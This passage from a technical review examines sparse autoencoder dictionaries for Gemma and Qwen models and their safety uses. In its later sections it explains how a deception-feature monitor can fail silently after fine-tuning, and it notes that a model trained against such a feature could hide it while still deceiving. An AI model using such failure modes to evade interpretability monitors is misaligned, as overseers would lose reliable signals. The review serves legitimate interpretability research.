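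Matryoshka dictionaries also did well on two tests of how cleanly a dictionary isolates a concept, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit presented at ICML 2026, concludes that researchers should not use these tests to evaluate SAEs. The gap in absorption is large enough that it is probably real, but it was measured on first letters, which are a much simpler concept than fraud or deception.

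According to DeepMind's release post, the method resolves certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. The technical paper shows that earlier features are active more often than later ones, as the method should ensure, but it reports no absorption score for the new dictionaries. It also leaves open whether the method helps with feature splitting, in which a general feature breaks up entirely into specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the method does not guarantee the same features from one training run to the next. Outsiders can examine this because DeepMind published several dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point, for one setting in each of the larger sets.

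### Fine-tuning a dictionary to follow its model

The first Gemma Scope already had some dictionaries for chat models. DeepMind trained them on the activations the chat models produced as they processed pretraining text formatted as user prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at DeepMind, suspected that such dictionaries would lack chat-specific features because the training text contained no replies from the model.

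For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two open collections, oasst1 and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and generated replies with the corresponding Gemma 3 chat model. They initialised each chat dictionary from the one trained on the pretrained model, then continued training on activations from these conversations. They report that starting this way speeds up training and stabilises sparsity. It also makes the two dictionaries directly comparable, since each feature in the chat dictionary begins as the feature with the same number in the pretrained one. They don't say how many features kept their meaning.

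The technical paper also doesn't give the number of training tokens, the cost, or the reconstruction error before and after fine-tuning. Its evaluations use pretraining text unless it states otherwise, so they don't measure how well the chat dictionaries reconstruct activations from chat. To support the recipe, the paper cites *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), which does report such figures for an earlier experiment.

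Kissane and colleagues trained a dictionary with about 131,000 features on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, using 800 million tokens. They then fine-tuned it on 5 million tokens of activations from the chat version. All three dictionaries in this table ran on the chat model:

| Dictionary | Active features per token | Variance explained | Increase in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base dictionary, unchanged | 170 | 32.2% | 0.14 |
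| Base dictionary, fine-tuned | 86 | 65.4% | 0.11 |
| Trained from scratch on the chat model | 101 | 69.4% | 0.08 |

Fine-tuning closed about nine tenths of the gap in variance explained and half of the gap in prediction loss. But about 0.2% of the chat model's tokens, nearly all start-of-text markers and newlines, have extremely large activations, which the unchanged dictionary reconstructed very badly. When Kissane and colleagues excluded these tokens, the unchanged dictionary explained 60.9% of the variance. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from fixing a few unusual tokens, and the benefit for ordinary text may be only a few percentage points.

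Such tokens could matter more in a reasoning model, because R1's attention sinks come near the end of its opening phrase rather than at the very start. Fine-tuning the dictionary on the model's own traces would expose it to these tokens wherever they occur.

The choice of text matters just as much. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on the Pile, a collection of general text rather than conversations. When they tested on Mistral's own replies to about 50 instructions, again without the extreme tokens, the dictionary trained from scratch on the chat model explained only 54.4%, and the unchanged one 49.7%. Moving to chat text lowered the scores more than using the wrong model's dictionary did. They suggested fine-tuning on the chat model's replies as a next step, which Gemma Scope 2 does.

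Smith and colleagues trained some dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others, then tested how well the features detected harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Both methods improved on the original dictionaries by about the same amount, so Smith and colleagues recommend fine-tuning because it is easier. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between the original dictionaries and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

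They also tried resetting some of the features at random before fine-tuning, in case the old features left no room for new ones. This made no clear difference to detection and seems to have made the features harder to interpret. One possible reason is that brief fine-tuning doesn't train the reset features enough. If a reasoning model has many features that its base model lacks, as Galichin and colleagues concluded, a dictionary for it might need more room or longer training than one for a chat model.

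Kissane and colleagues retrained their dictionary on 160 times fewer tokens than training from scratch would have needed. The number of training steps fell only by a factor of ten because they used smaller batches, but storage depends on the number of tokens. At two bytes per number, 5 million activations from Mistral-7B take up about 41 GB and fit on an ordinary laptop, while 800 million take up 6.6 TB. Starting from a different model's dictionary reduces training less. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved dictionaries from small models to larger ones and cut training compute by up to half.

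Fine-tuning a dictionary may take more data for some pairs of models. In the first generation of Gemma, Kissane and colleagues found that dictionaries for the 2B base model did not transfer to its chat version, whose weights had changed an unusual amount. They didn't test whether fine-tuning the dictionaries would fix this. Reasoning training can also involve much more data than a light chat fine-tune, so 5 million tokens is only a starting estimate for a reasoning model.

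The Gemma Scope 2 chat dictionaries are a doubtful choice for long traces. Their training prompts come from everyday chatbot conversations, which probably contain few long proofs or repeated corrections. Galichin and colleagues recovered most of their hand-checked features only when the training text included reasoning traces. A team adapting a dictionary to a reasoning model should therefore train it on traces that the model wrote, and measure the error on new traces before and after training, counting the extreme tokens separately.

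### Safety-relevant features: purposes and results

DeepMind wants researchers to use the release to study jailbreaks, hallucinations, sycophancy and refusals, and to audit AI agents. It offers the chat dictionaries in particular for studying chain-of-thought faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning a model writes matches the process that produced its answer. The results so far are much more limited. The release post lists safety research on hallucination, on secrets stored in a model and on training safer models, but that research used the first Gemma Scope. DeepMind had lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs by the time of the new release.

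The main demonstration is Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2*, an interactive page about the 27B chat model. Visitors can browse features related to safety and alignment, test which features their own text activates, and trace circuits. DeepMind's post describes a feature that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails, and a set of pirate features that make the model answer as a pirate. These examples show that some features have plausible safety labels and that steering can change the model's manner. Neither page reports how often the scam feature fails to activate on a scam or activates on an honest email.

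The labels need the same checks as other dictionaries' labels. In the layer 53 SAE, Neuronpedia labels feature 8822 "Google DeepMind safety guidelines" and feature 3527 "safety guidelines". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote both labels, and the first has no score for how well it predicts the feature's activity. The two features may respond to different kinds of text that the labels don't distinguish, or one concept may have split in two. On the positive side, Neuronpedia searched for example passages in 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens each. That is much more text than it searched for the distilled R1 model, and DeepMind fine-tuned the dictionary on the same kind of text.

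Nobody seems to have published a test of chain-of-thought faithfulness with Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues list it among their open problems, asking what changes inside a model when its reasoning is unfaithful. The closest published work is by Ma and colleagues, who searched for reasoning features and found none in the Gemma 3 chat models. But they tested what single features respond to, and a feature that fails those tests could still reveal that a model relied on something its written reasoning leaves out.

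A direct test could add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. The researcher would collect cases in which the hint changes Gemma's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, then find the features that respond to the hint. If suppressing those features restored the original answer, and suppressing random features of similar strength did not, the dictionary would have revealed an influence that the written reasoning left out. The test should also include a linear probe for the hint, since a probe might find the same influence with less work. Even if the test succeeded on Gemma 3, reasoning models would still need to be tested, because training on long traces may change how closely the written reasoning follows the computation.

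## Qwen-Scope: a developer's dictionaries used in safety training

The Qwen team at Alibaba released its dictionaries in May 2026, together with experiments on their use in training. *Qwen-Scope* describes using them to classify toxicity, generate safety data, discourage unwanted language switching through a training loss, and teach models not to repeat themselves endlessly. All four uses deal with behaviour that people can check in the text a model reads or writes. *Qwen-Scope* mentions studying reasoning traces and detecting deception only as future uses.

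### Seven models, six of them base models

The release has 14 groups of SAEs, with 544 dictionaries in total, all for the residual stream. Each group covers every layer of one model at one setting.

| Model | Version | Layers | Features per layer | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | base | 28 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | base | 36 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | base | 24 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
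| Qwen3.5-9B | base | 32 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | instruction-tuned | 64 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | base | 48 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 50 (smaller) or 100 (larger) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | base | 40 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 50 (smaller) or 100 (larger) |

Six of the seven sets of dictionaries are for base models, but most people who use Qwen run the post-trained versions, which follow instructions and can write a reasoning trace. Only the Qwen3.5-27B set is for a post-trained model, so it is the natural choice for studying reasoning. However, the team trained all the dictionaries on Qwen's in-house pretraining data, so even the 27B set may lack features that occur mainly in reasoning traces. Google DeepMind, by contrast, fine-tuned its chat dictionaries on the chat models' own replies.

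*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides alternative SAEs for the smaller models, namely the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These SAEs cover the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. Their training text, FineWeb-Edu, is public, so others can repeat the training. But its educational web pages are no closer to reasoning traces than Qwen's own data is.

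The 27B set is larger than the model it describes. Each feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction with 5,120 entries each, so one group has

81,920 × 5,120 × 2 × 64 ≈ 53.7 billion parameters,

about twice as many as the model. At two bytes per parameter, that is 107 GB for all layers but only 1.7 GB for one. A researcher who already knows which layer to study can work with a small download.

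The model card for one of the larger dictionaries, also called *Qwen-Scope*, lists Qwen's own licence instead of a standard open-source one. The paper forbids using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", or to generate harmful content. Anyone who plans to steer a Qwen model in a product, or towards harmful output in a security test, should check these terms first.

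One user has trained dictionaries for all 64 layers of the newer Qwen3.8-27B, mostly to speed up code generation. The model card, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, lists an early version trained on 50 million tokens of code and a later one trained on 110 million. The early version lost 8.5% on the card's reconstruction measure when tested on the model's thinking text, and the later one lost 16%. The extra training on code seems to have made the dictionary worse at reconstructing thinking text.

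The four main experiments in *Qwen-Scope* pair dictionaries and models as follows:

| Use | Source of the dictionary | Model run or trained | Comparisons in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | Qwen3-1.7B and 8B, base | the same base models | none with another kind of classifier |
| Safety data | Qwen3-8B, layer 30 | Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning | ordinary data, random synthetic data |
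| Language-switching loss | Qwen3-1.7B and 8B, base | the same models during fine-tuning | ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, a penalty |
| Repetitive examples | Qwen3-1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B | fine-tuned versions during reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning without them |

For the safety data, the paper calls Qwen3-8B "our base model" but does not make clear whether this means the base version, for which the team released dictionaries, or just the model that training started from. The models in the repetition experiment had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, while the released dictionaries for all three sizes are for base models.

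### A toxicity classifier made of a few features

The classifier needs no training beyond the choice of features. The team took about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half toxic and half clean, and set aside 1,000 per language for testing. On the rest, it scored each feature by how much more often it was active on toxic texts:

Δ = P(active | toxic) − P(active | clean)

A feature counts as active on a text if its strength is above zero on at least one token. The team kept the one, two, five or ten features with the highest Δ in a layer and classified a text as toxic if any of them was active.

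In English, the best layer of each model reached an F1 score above 0.90. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. Since half of the test texts are toxic, flagging everything would score 0.67. The team picked the best layer by its test score, which inflates the result a little, but taking the layer with the highest Δ worked almost as well. Using more than a few features helped little. In languages where no single layer worked well, combining the best feature from several layers often helped.

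Features chosen on English text also worked on other languages, but unevenly. *Qwen-Scope* reports strong transfer to Russian, French and several other European languages, and much weaker transfer to Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Transfer was better in the 8B model than in the 1.7B model. The languages shared more of their top features in the middle layers than near the input or output, which suggests that some of the features respond to more than particular words. However, related languages share many words, including insults, so vocabulary could explain part of the transfer.

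With only 10% of the data for choosing features, or about 400 texts per language, the feature classifier kept about 99% of its average F1. The team presents this as a reason to use features instead of training a classifier. But it doesn't report how well a linear probe, a small text classifier or a list of offensive words would do with the same texts. The probe would be easy to test because it uses the same activations that go into the SAE. When Smith and colleagues ran such a comparison on harmful requests, the probe did better than the dictionaries. An advantage of the feature classifier is that a reviewer can trace each flag to one feature on one token.

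The rule would also need a higher threshold or an adjustment for length before anyone used it to monitor long reasoning traces. Suppose a feature is wrongly active on one token in 10,000, with independent errors. The classifier would then flag 1% of clean texts with 100 tokens, 10% of those with 1,000 and 86% of those with 20,000.

### What a set of prompts covers

Researchers can also describe a whole dataset by the features it activates. The Qwen team first tried this on benchmarks, recording the features active on the last token of each question and combining them into one set for the whole benchmark. If a few questions activate most of that set, the benchmark is probably redundant, and a small part of it should be enough to rank models.

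To test this, the team evaluated 26 partly trained models on 17 benchmarks and measured how quickly random subsets of the questions reproduced the full ranking. The feature-based measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with this result. But both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, since 10% of a large benchmark is a bigger sample than 10% of a small one. The team points to exceptions, such as SuperGPQA, which has 26,529 questions and fairly low redundancy. The team doesn't report how well the number of questions alone would predict the ranking.

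Comparing fingerprints also shows how much two benchmarks overlap. MATH activates 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. The team concludes that a test suite with MATH can drop GSM8K. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, feature overlap correlated with similarity in model scores at 0.68, or 0.76 after an adjustment for general ability. The pairs come from only eight benchmarks, so they are weaker evidence than 28 independent comparisons would be. None of the 17 benchmarks tests safety, although a similar analysis might help a safety team find gaps in its test set.

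### Writing safety data for features that the existing data misses

The safety-data experiment uses the same idea of coverage to decide which examples to write. Its premise is that a model learns many harmful concepts during pretraining, while safety training teaches it to refuse only some of them. The method has four steps:

1. Run a sample of existing safety data through the model and record which features it activates.
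2. Ask a language model to judge from each feature's description whether the feature is relevant to safety, and give priority to relevant features that the sample never activates.
3. Have a language model write a direct request based on each description, then rewrite it in the style of a jailbreak. Add a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it is benign.
4. Keep the example only if it activates the intended feature.

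The synthetic data made with this method activated 99.74% of the target features. The same number of safety examples written without targets did not activate a substantial share of them. The high coverage is close to guaranteed, since the last step discards every example that misses its target. Training a model on the data is a more useful test.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, plus various amounts of safety data. The ordinary safety data came from WildJailbreak, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts, as did the test prompts. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that the model answered, and safety accuracy is the average of the two rates of correct behaviour. *Qwen-Scope* gives these results:

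| Safety data added | Attack success | Refusals of benign prompts | Safety accuracy | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% | 51.94 | 79.00 |
| 8,000 ordinary | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% | 53.05 | 73.71 |
| 40,000 ordinary | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25% | 47.50 | 76.12 |
| 120,000 ordinary | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% | 48.06 | 82.56 |
| 200,000 ordinary | 24.0% | 19.0% | 78.50% | 47.50 | 82.71 |
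| 4,000 ordinary + 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% | 48.98 | 74.45 |
| 4,000 ordinary + 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% | 53.23 | 77.03 |

IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions. Scores on three other tests of general ability, TruthfulQA, MMLU and BBH, varied by less than three points.

The paper describes the six-point gain over 8,000 ordinary examples as an improvement in safety. All of the gain comes from fewer refusals of benign prompts, which fell from 34.5% to 20.5%. Attack success rose slightly, from 22% to 24%. The comparison with random synthetic data shows the same pattern, with attack success rising from 20% to 24%. A developer whose users complain about needless refusals would welcome this trade, but one worried about serious misuse might not.

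Some of these differences may be due to chance. All the rates are multiples of half a point, which would fit a test with about 200 prompts of each kind. At that size, a rise from 22% to 24% is only four prompts and could easily be chance, but a 14-point drop in refusals is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. Variation between training runs is harder to judge because the team reports one result for each mixture. Refusals rose from 34.5% to 43% when the ordinary data grew from 8,000 to 40,000 examples, then fell to 21.5% at 120,000. This irregular pattern suggests that the exact mixture, or chance variation in training, matters a good deal.

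The random synthetic data is a good control because it shows that adding machine-written examples isn't enough. But it doesn't show that the activations matter, since the feature-driven method also gives the writing model thousands of specific topics. One further control could use the same feature descriptions as topics but skip the check in the last step. Another could use topics a language model listed without a dictionary. If either worked as well, the benefit would come from varied topics. The team repeated the experiment with Gemini 3 Flash writing the examples and got similar results, so the gain doesn't depend on one writing model.

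### Selecting existing safety data instead

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method with a dictionary from a different model family. It used Llama Scope at layer 24 of the Llama-3.1-8B base model to choose prompts from existing datasets, then trained a Llama 3.1 model and Qwen3.5-9B-Base on those prompts.

Li and colleagues scored each feature by the difference in its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), between safety prompts and general ones, where p is the fraction of prompts that activate it. A feature active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general ones scores 3.0, while one active in 60% and 40% scores only 0.8. The toxicity classifier's Δ would rank the second feature higher, because its frequencies differ by 20 percentage points and the first feature's by only 1.9. Log-odds therefore favour rare, specific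 features, which suits a search for unusual risks. They then repeatedly added the prompt with the most new safety features per word. Without the division by length, the method favoured long jailbreak prompts, and the trained model did worse on short, plainly harmful questions.

The final dataset has 1,200 harmful prompts and 1,200 harmless ones that look harmful. For the second half, language models repeatedly rewrote selected prompts until a safety classifier wrongly flagged them. The table shows averages over six safety tests and five tests of needless refusal:

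| Training data | Llama 3.1, unsafe answers | Llama 3.1, needless refusals | Qwen3.5-9B, unsafe answers | Qwen3.5-9B, needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 examples, features chosen by log-odds | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| 2,400 examples, features chosen by a language model | 4.5% | 39.1% | 8.9% | 18.8% |
| 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge | 2.3% | 52.1% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| 2,400 random examples from WildJailbreak | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
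| All 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

TRIDENT-Edge, the source of the harmful prompts, contains no examples of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The large drop in refusals compared with its random subset could therefore be due entirely to the added half of the dataset rather than the dictionary. Random prompts rewritten in the same way would be a fairer comparison, but the main results don't include them.

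The second row is more informative because only the method of choosing features changes. In the Llama model, features that a language model picked from their descriptions led to a refusal rate 11 points higher than features picked by log-odds, with almost the same rate of unsafe answers. In Qwen, the difference was three points, with slightly fewer unsafe answers. The Qwen team's method relies on a language model to judge the descriptions, so it might benefit from a score based on activations.

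The Qwen team argues that such data helps because features reveal concepts that the model knows but hasn't learned to act on. But Li and colleagues chose prompts with a Llama dictionary and got good results in a Qwen model, even though the dictionary couldn't reveal that model's particular gaps. Much of the benefit may therefore come from general variety in the prompts.

### A training loss against unwanted language switching

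Multilingual models occasionally insert words from a language the user didn't request. In one *Qwen-Scope* example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into an English answer. The team ranked the active features and found that a Chinese-language feature (number 6159) was unusually strong. When they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English. In another example, strengthening a classical-Chinese feature changed the style of a story. Each is a single demonstration, but the work on language switching goes beyond this one example.

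Across five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, the Chinese feature grew stronger over the tokens before an unexpected Chinese word. Subtracting the feature's direction at the last layer, on the token just before the switch, reduced switching. Subtracting the feature of an unrelated language had hardly any effect. Like Fang and colleagues' last-layer steering, this subtraction may mainly lower the scores of Chinese words, so intervening in an earlier layer would give stronger evidence of what causes the switch.

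The team then built the suppression into fine-tuning so that the finished model needs no intervention. To discourage switches into a language such as Chinese, the loss adds a penalty on text in each other language j:

L = L(text) + λ · average of Σ max(0, f(x) − αⱼ)

L(text) is the usual loss for predicting the next token, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the sum covers the Chinese-language features. The value f(x) is a feature's strength before the sparsity rule, so it can be negative. The baseline αⱼ is the feature's average value on language j before training. If a Chinese feature averages −2 on Korean text and reaches 1 on some token, the penalty is 3. With a baseline of zero, the penalty would be only 1, and a rise from −2 to −0.5 would add no penalty, even though it might be an early sign of a switch to Chinese.

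The team applied this loss to base models with their own dictionaries. With 210,000 training examples, the share of answers that switched into each language was:

| Method | 1.7B, Chinese | 1.7B, Russian | 1.7B, Korean | 8B, Chinese | 8B, Russian | 8B, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81% | 0.19% | 0.36% | 0.96% | 0.16% | 0.43% |
| With GRPO | 0.66% | 0.11% | 0.34% | 0.70% | 0.09% | 0.22% |
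| With a penalty | 0.53% | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.70% | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| With the dictionary loss | 0.22% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.66% | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The dictionary loss is clearly best in the smaller model. In the larger one, it beats the two alternatives on Chinese by 0.04 percentage points, or four answers in 10,000. With 110,000 training examples, GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1, was slightly better at preventing switches into Russian in the 8B model. The switch rate was 0.06%, against 0.07% for the dictionary loss, although the paper says its method consistently beats all the baselines. Effects on other abilities were mixed. The 8B model lost about two points on MMLU and three on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but gained about two on HumanEval, a programming test.

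These baselines are better than those in the toxicity experiment, but none tests whether the direction has to come from a dictionary. Subtracting the average activation on other languages from the average on Chinese text also gives a direction, which the same loss could penalise. Such a direction beat SAE features in the earlier language-steering test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though at a different layer. The team also did not test long reasoning traces, where language mixing was a problem for R1-Zero.

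Safety researchers might want to use the same kind of loss on a feature for deception, but a model could learn to suppress the feature and go on deceiving. The team knows that language switching itself became rarer because a simple program can check the output for Chinese characters. Deception has no such check, so anyone who trains against a deception feature would need a measure of honesty that was not used in training.

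### Steering a model into mistakes it should avoid

The last experiment concerns answers that get stuck in an endless loop. These are rare during reinforcement learning, so the model gets little chance to learn from them. The Qwen team therefore steers the model into repeating itself and includes the result among its attempts.

To find features linked to repetition, the team collected natural loops and compared feature activations at a token's first appearance with those at its last repetition. Since the token is the same both times, a feature that just detects it shouldn't stand out. Strengthening the selected features caused repetition in normal answers, and suppressing them reduced it in answers prone to loops. But the features were also active when a user asked the model to repeat an instruction and when the model copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. The team therefore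 decided against a loss like the one for language switching, because it might have made the model worse at legitimate repetition.

During training, the model writes several normal attempts at each task and one steered attempt. The algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, compares each reward r with the others for the same task:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If the eighth is instead steered into a loop and fails, its advantage is −2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of +0.38. Training then makes the loop much less likely and the correct answers slightly more likely.

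*Qwen-Scope* reports that the share of answers with endless repetition, measured on about 10,000 held-out prompts, fell quickly to a very low level in all three models, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. Accuracy on MGSM, a set of multilingual mathematics problems, was also higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 5.9 points in the 1.7B model, 1.4 in the 8B model and 4.8 in the 30B model. Scores for following instructions were 1 to 1.5 points lower in the two larger models.

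The calculation above suggests that the gains in mathematics could come from adding any failed attempt, repetitive or not, because it gives the model something to learn from on tasks it would otherwise always get right. DAPO normally avoids such tasks by sampling new ones until the rewards differ, but the team turned this step off in both the baseline and its own method to save time. A baseline with that step, or with one deliberately wrong but non-repetitive answer, would show how much of the gain comes from repetition.

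It is also unclear whether the method needs a dictionary, because repetition is easy to fake and to detect. A program could copy the last sentence of an answer fifty times, or subtract reward whenever it detects a loop. The steered text may be closer to what the model would write in a real loop, which could make it more useful for training, but the paper compares its method only with ordinary reinforcement learning. The approach would be more valuable for rare failures that are hard to fake, if a dictionary has a feature for them.

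The team had first tried steering in the opposite direction, to produce better answers for the model to imitate. This failed because steering wasn't enough to get multi-step problems right, and it could make the text less fluent, a flaw the model might then learn to copy. The failure fits poorly with the accuracy gains that Galichin and colleagues reported from steering reasoning features, although the Qwen-Scope paper gives no figures for it.

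### Use by other researchers

Little independent work has used these dictionaries so far. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested how well six of them reconstruct activations from Qwen3-8B-Base. Live inference is off for both Qwen3.5-2B and the 27B model on Neuronpedia's release page, *Qwen-Scope*.

Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained their own SAEs for *Teach the Way It Thinks*, a study of how to choose data for reinforcement learning, because no public SAEs for Qwen models existed when they began. Training took 352 GPU-hours for layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 116 for layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B. They recommend the Qwen team's dictionaries for future work.

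Their method selects and orders mathematics problems. For selection, they calculate how training on a problem would change Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and express that change in terms of SAE features. They keep problems with a strong effect, drop those whose effect resembles a stronger problem's effect, and add problems the model always fails. For the order, they use features from Qwen3-1.7B to sort the problems into ten clusters and predict how hard each one is. Training then goes from easy to hard, with each batch drawn mostly from one cluster. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 52.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO, while using about 43% of the problems.

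Unlike the Qwen team, Jing and colleagues tested whether the dictionary was needed, by running the same procedures on the model's raw activations and gradients:

| Part of the method | Ordinary GRPO | Raw model signals | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting problems | 49.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Ordering and batching | 49.5% | 50.3% | 52.5% |

SAE features did better in both cases. For ordering and batching, half of the 2.2-point advantage comes from AIME 2024, where 40.0% and 33.3% differ by two problems out of 30. The advantage in selection is firmer, because the AIME scores were equal and the gain came from larger benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH500. Ordering the problems with a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B also gave 50.4%, slightly above ordinary GRPO but well below the 52.5% from the Qwen3 dictionary.

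## Using a dictionary on a model from another training run

Because *Qwen-Scope* mostly covers base models, researchers studying Qwen's reasoning models usually have to train a new dictionary or borrow one from a related model. Borrowing takes almost no work, and early tests on chat models were encouraging. However, those tests mostly measured how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, and safety researchers also need to know whether the feature labels are still accurate for the new model.

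The word "transfer" covers several situations. A researcher may run a base model's dictionary on a version with further training, such as a chat or reasoning model, on a compressed copy, or on a version extended to accept images. They may also train two dictionaries separately and then try to match their features. Matching is difficult even when both dictionaries describe the same model, because training can divide the same activations into features in more than one way.

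### Four measures of transfer

Unexplained variance shows how badly a dictionary rebuilds the activations. Loss recovered puts the damage to the model's predictions on a scale, where 100% means no damage:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_D) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_D is the loss with the dictionary's reconstructions in place, and L₀ is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. In the 2024 tests by Kissane and colleagues, L was 1.70 and L₀ was 10.37 for Mistral-7B-Instruct on web text. With the base model's dictionary, L_D was 1.80, so the score, (L₀ − L_D) / (L₀ − L), is 8.57 / 8.67, or 98.9%. Setting a whole activation to zero raises the loss so much that even a mediocre dictionary scores well, a weakness Kissane and colleagues acknowledge.

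Both measures are averages over all features and tokens. Researchers can run the same text through both models and compare which features are active on each token to learn about single features. The usual score is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one. Researchers can also test whether a feature has the same causal effect in both models by strengthening it in each and comparing how the output changes.

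The averages don't always agree with each other. Kissane and colleagues tested three chat models on web text, leaving out the tokens with extremely large activations:

| Chat model | Dictionary from | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat model | 101 | 31% | 99.0% |
| Mistral-7B | base model | 126 | 39% | 98.9% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | chat model | 27 | 24% | 95.8% |
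| Qwen1.5-0.5B | base model | 18 | 41% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 2B, first generation | chat model | 60 | 21% | 99.4% |
| Gemma 2B, first generation | base model | 219 | 1,599% | 25.3% |

The Gemma dictionary clearly failed, with an error sixteen times as large as the error from always guessing the average activation. The Qwen results are more puzzling because the base model's dictionary recovers more of the chat model's loss than the chat model's own dictionary does, but explains much less of the variance.

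A likely explanation is that the borrowed dictionary partly undoes the chat training. Qwen's base model predicts web text better than its chat version, with a loss of 2.29 against 2.99. A dictionary that rebuilds only what the base model would have represented could push the chat model back towards the base model and so lower its loss on web text. On user messages in some conversations, the base dictionary reduced the chat model's loss from its normal 4.20 to 3.69. Kissane and colleagues warn that this figure is hard to interpret, because chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write.

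Similarly, a base model's dictionary could remove much of what reasoning training added to a model and still score well on web text. A safer test is to compare the model's full output probabilities with and without the dictionary, using a measure such as KL divergence, which counts any change from the model's normal behaviour as damage.

### How a label can fail while reconstruction stays good

Suppose a base model's dictionary has a feature labelled "deception". It has the direction d, with length 1, and is active when the activation's component along d is above a threshold of 0.6. In the base model, deceptive text adds a vector of length 1 in exactly this direction, so the feature's strength is 1. Further training then rotates the model's direction for deception by an angle θ. The component along d falls to cos θ. The rest of the vector is perpendicular to d and has a squared length of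 sin² θ, which this feature can't rebuild:

| Rotation | Component along d | Is the feature active? | Share of squared length missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | yes | 0% |
| 20° | 0.94 | yes | 12% |
| 40° | 0.77 | yes | 41% |
| 60° | 0.50 | no | 100% |

The concept is equally strong in every row. After a rotation of 40°, a safety monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature is active still works, but one with an alarm threshold of 0.8, chosen from readings on the base model, does not. The feature becomes inactive at about 53°. At 60°, the monitor would report zero on both deceptive and honest text, so its operator would have no sign of the failure.

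Training can also cause false alarms. If it moves the direction for role-play from 80° to 50° away from d, that direction's component along d rises from 0.17 to 0.64. The monitor would then report deception whenever the model writes fiction.

The reconstruction error may reveal neither problem. The dictionary could have another feature, labelled "bargaining", that lies in the plane of the rotation and is perpendicular to d. After a 60° rotation, the deception vector has a component of 0.87 along this feature, which becomes active and reduces the missed share of the squared length from 100% to 25%. The deception feature is still inactive, and the label on the active feature is wrong.

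Averaging over tokens hides even the complete loss of a rare concept. If deception occurs on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 5% of the variation on those tokens, losing it raises the overall unexplained variance by only 0.005 percentage points. That difference would be too small to detect in any of the comparisons above.

A linear map from the new model's activations to the old model's, fitted on the same text, could correct for training that rotated every direction in the same way. Chen and colleagues use such maps to move dictionaries between models of different sizes. They found that features for meaning transferred noticeably differently from features for text structure, so a single map is unlikely to correct every feature equally well.

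### Tests on chat models and small fine-tunes

Kissane and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the residual streams of base and chat models are often very similar, and that researchers can probably use base dictionaries on chat models. They tested only a middle layer of each model and left the comparison of individual features to later work.

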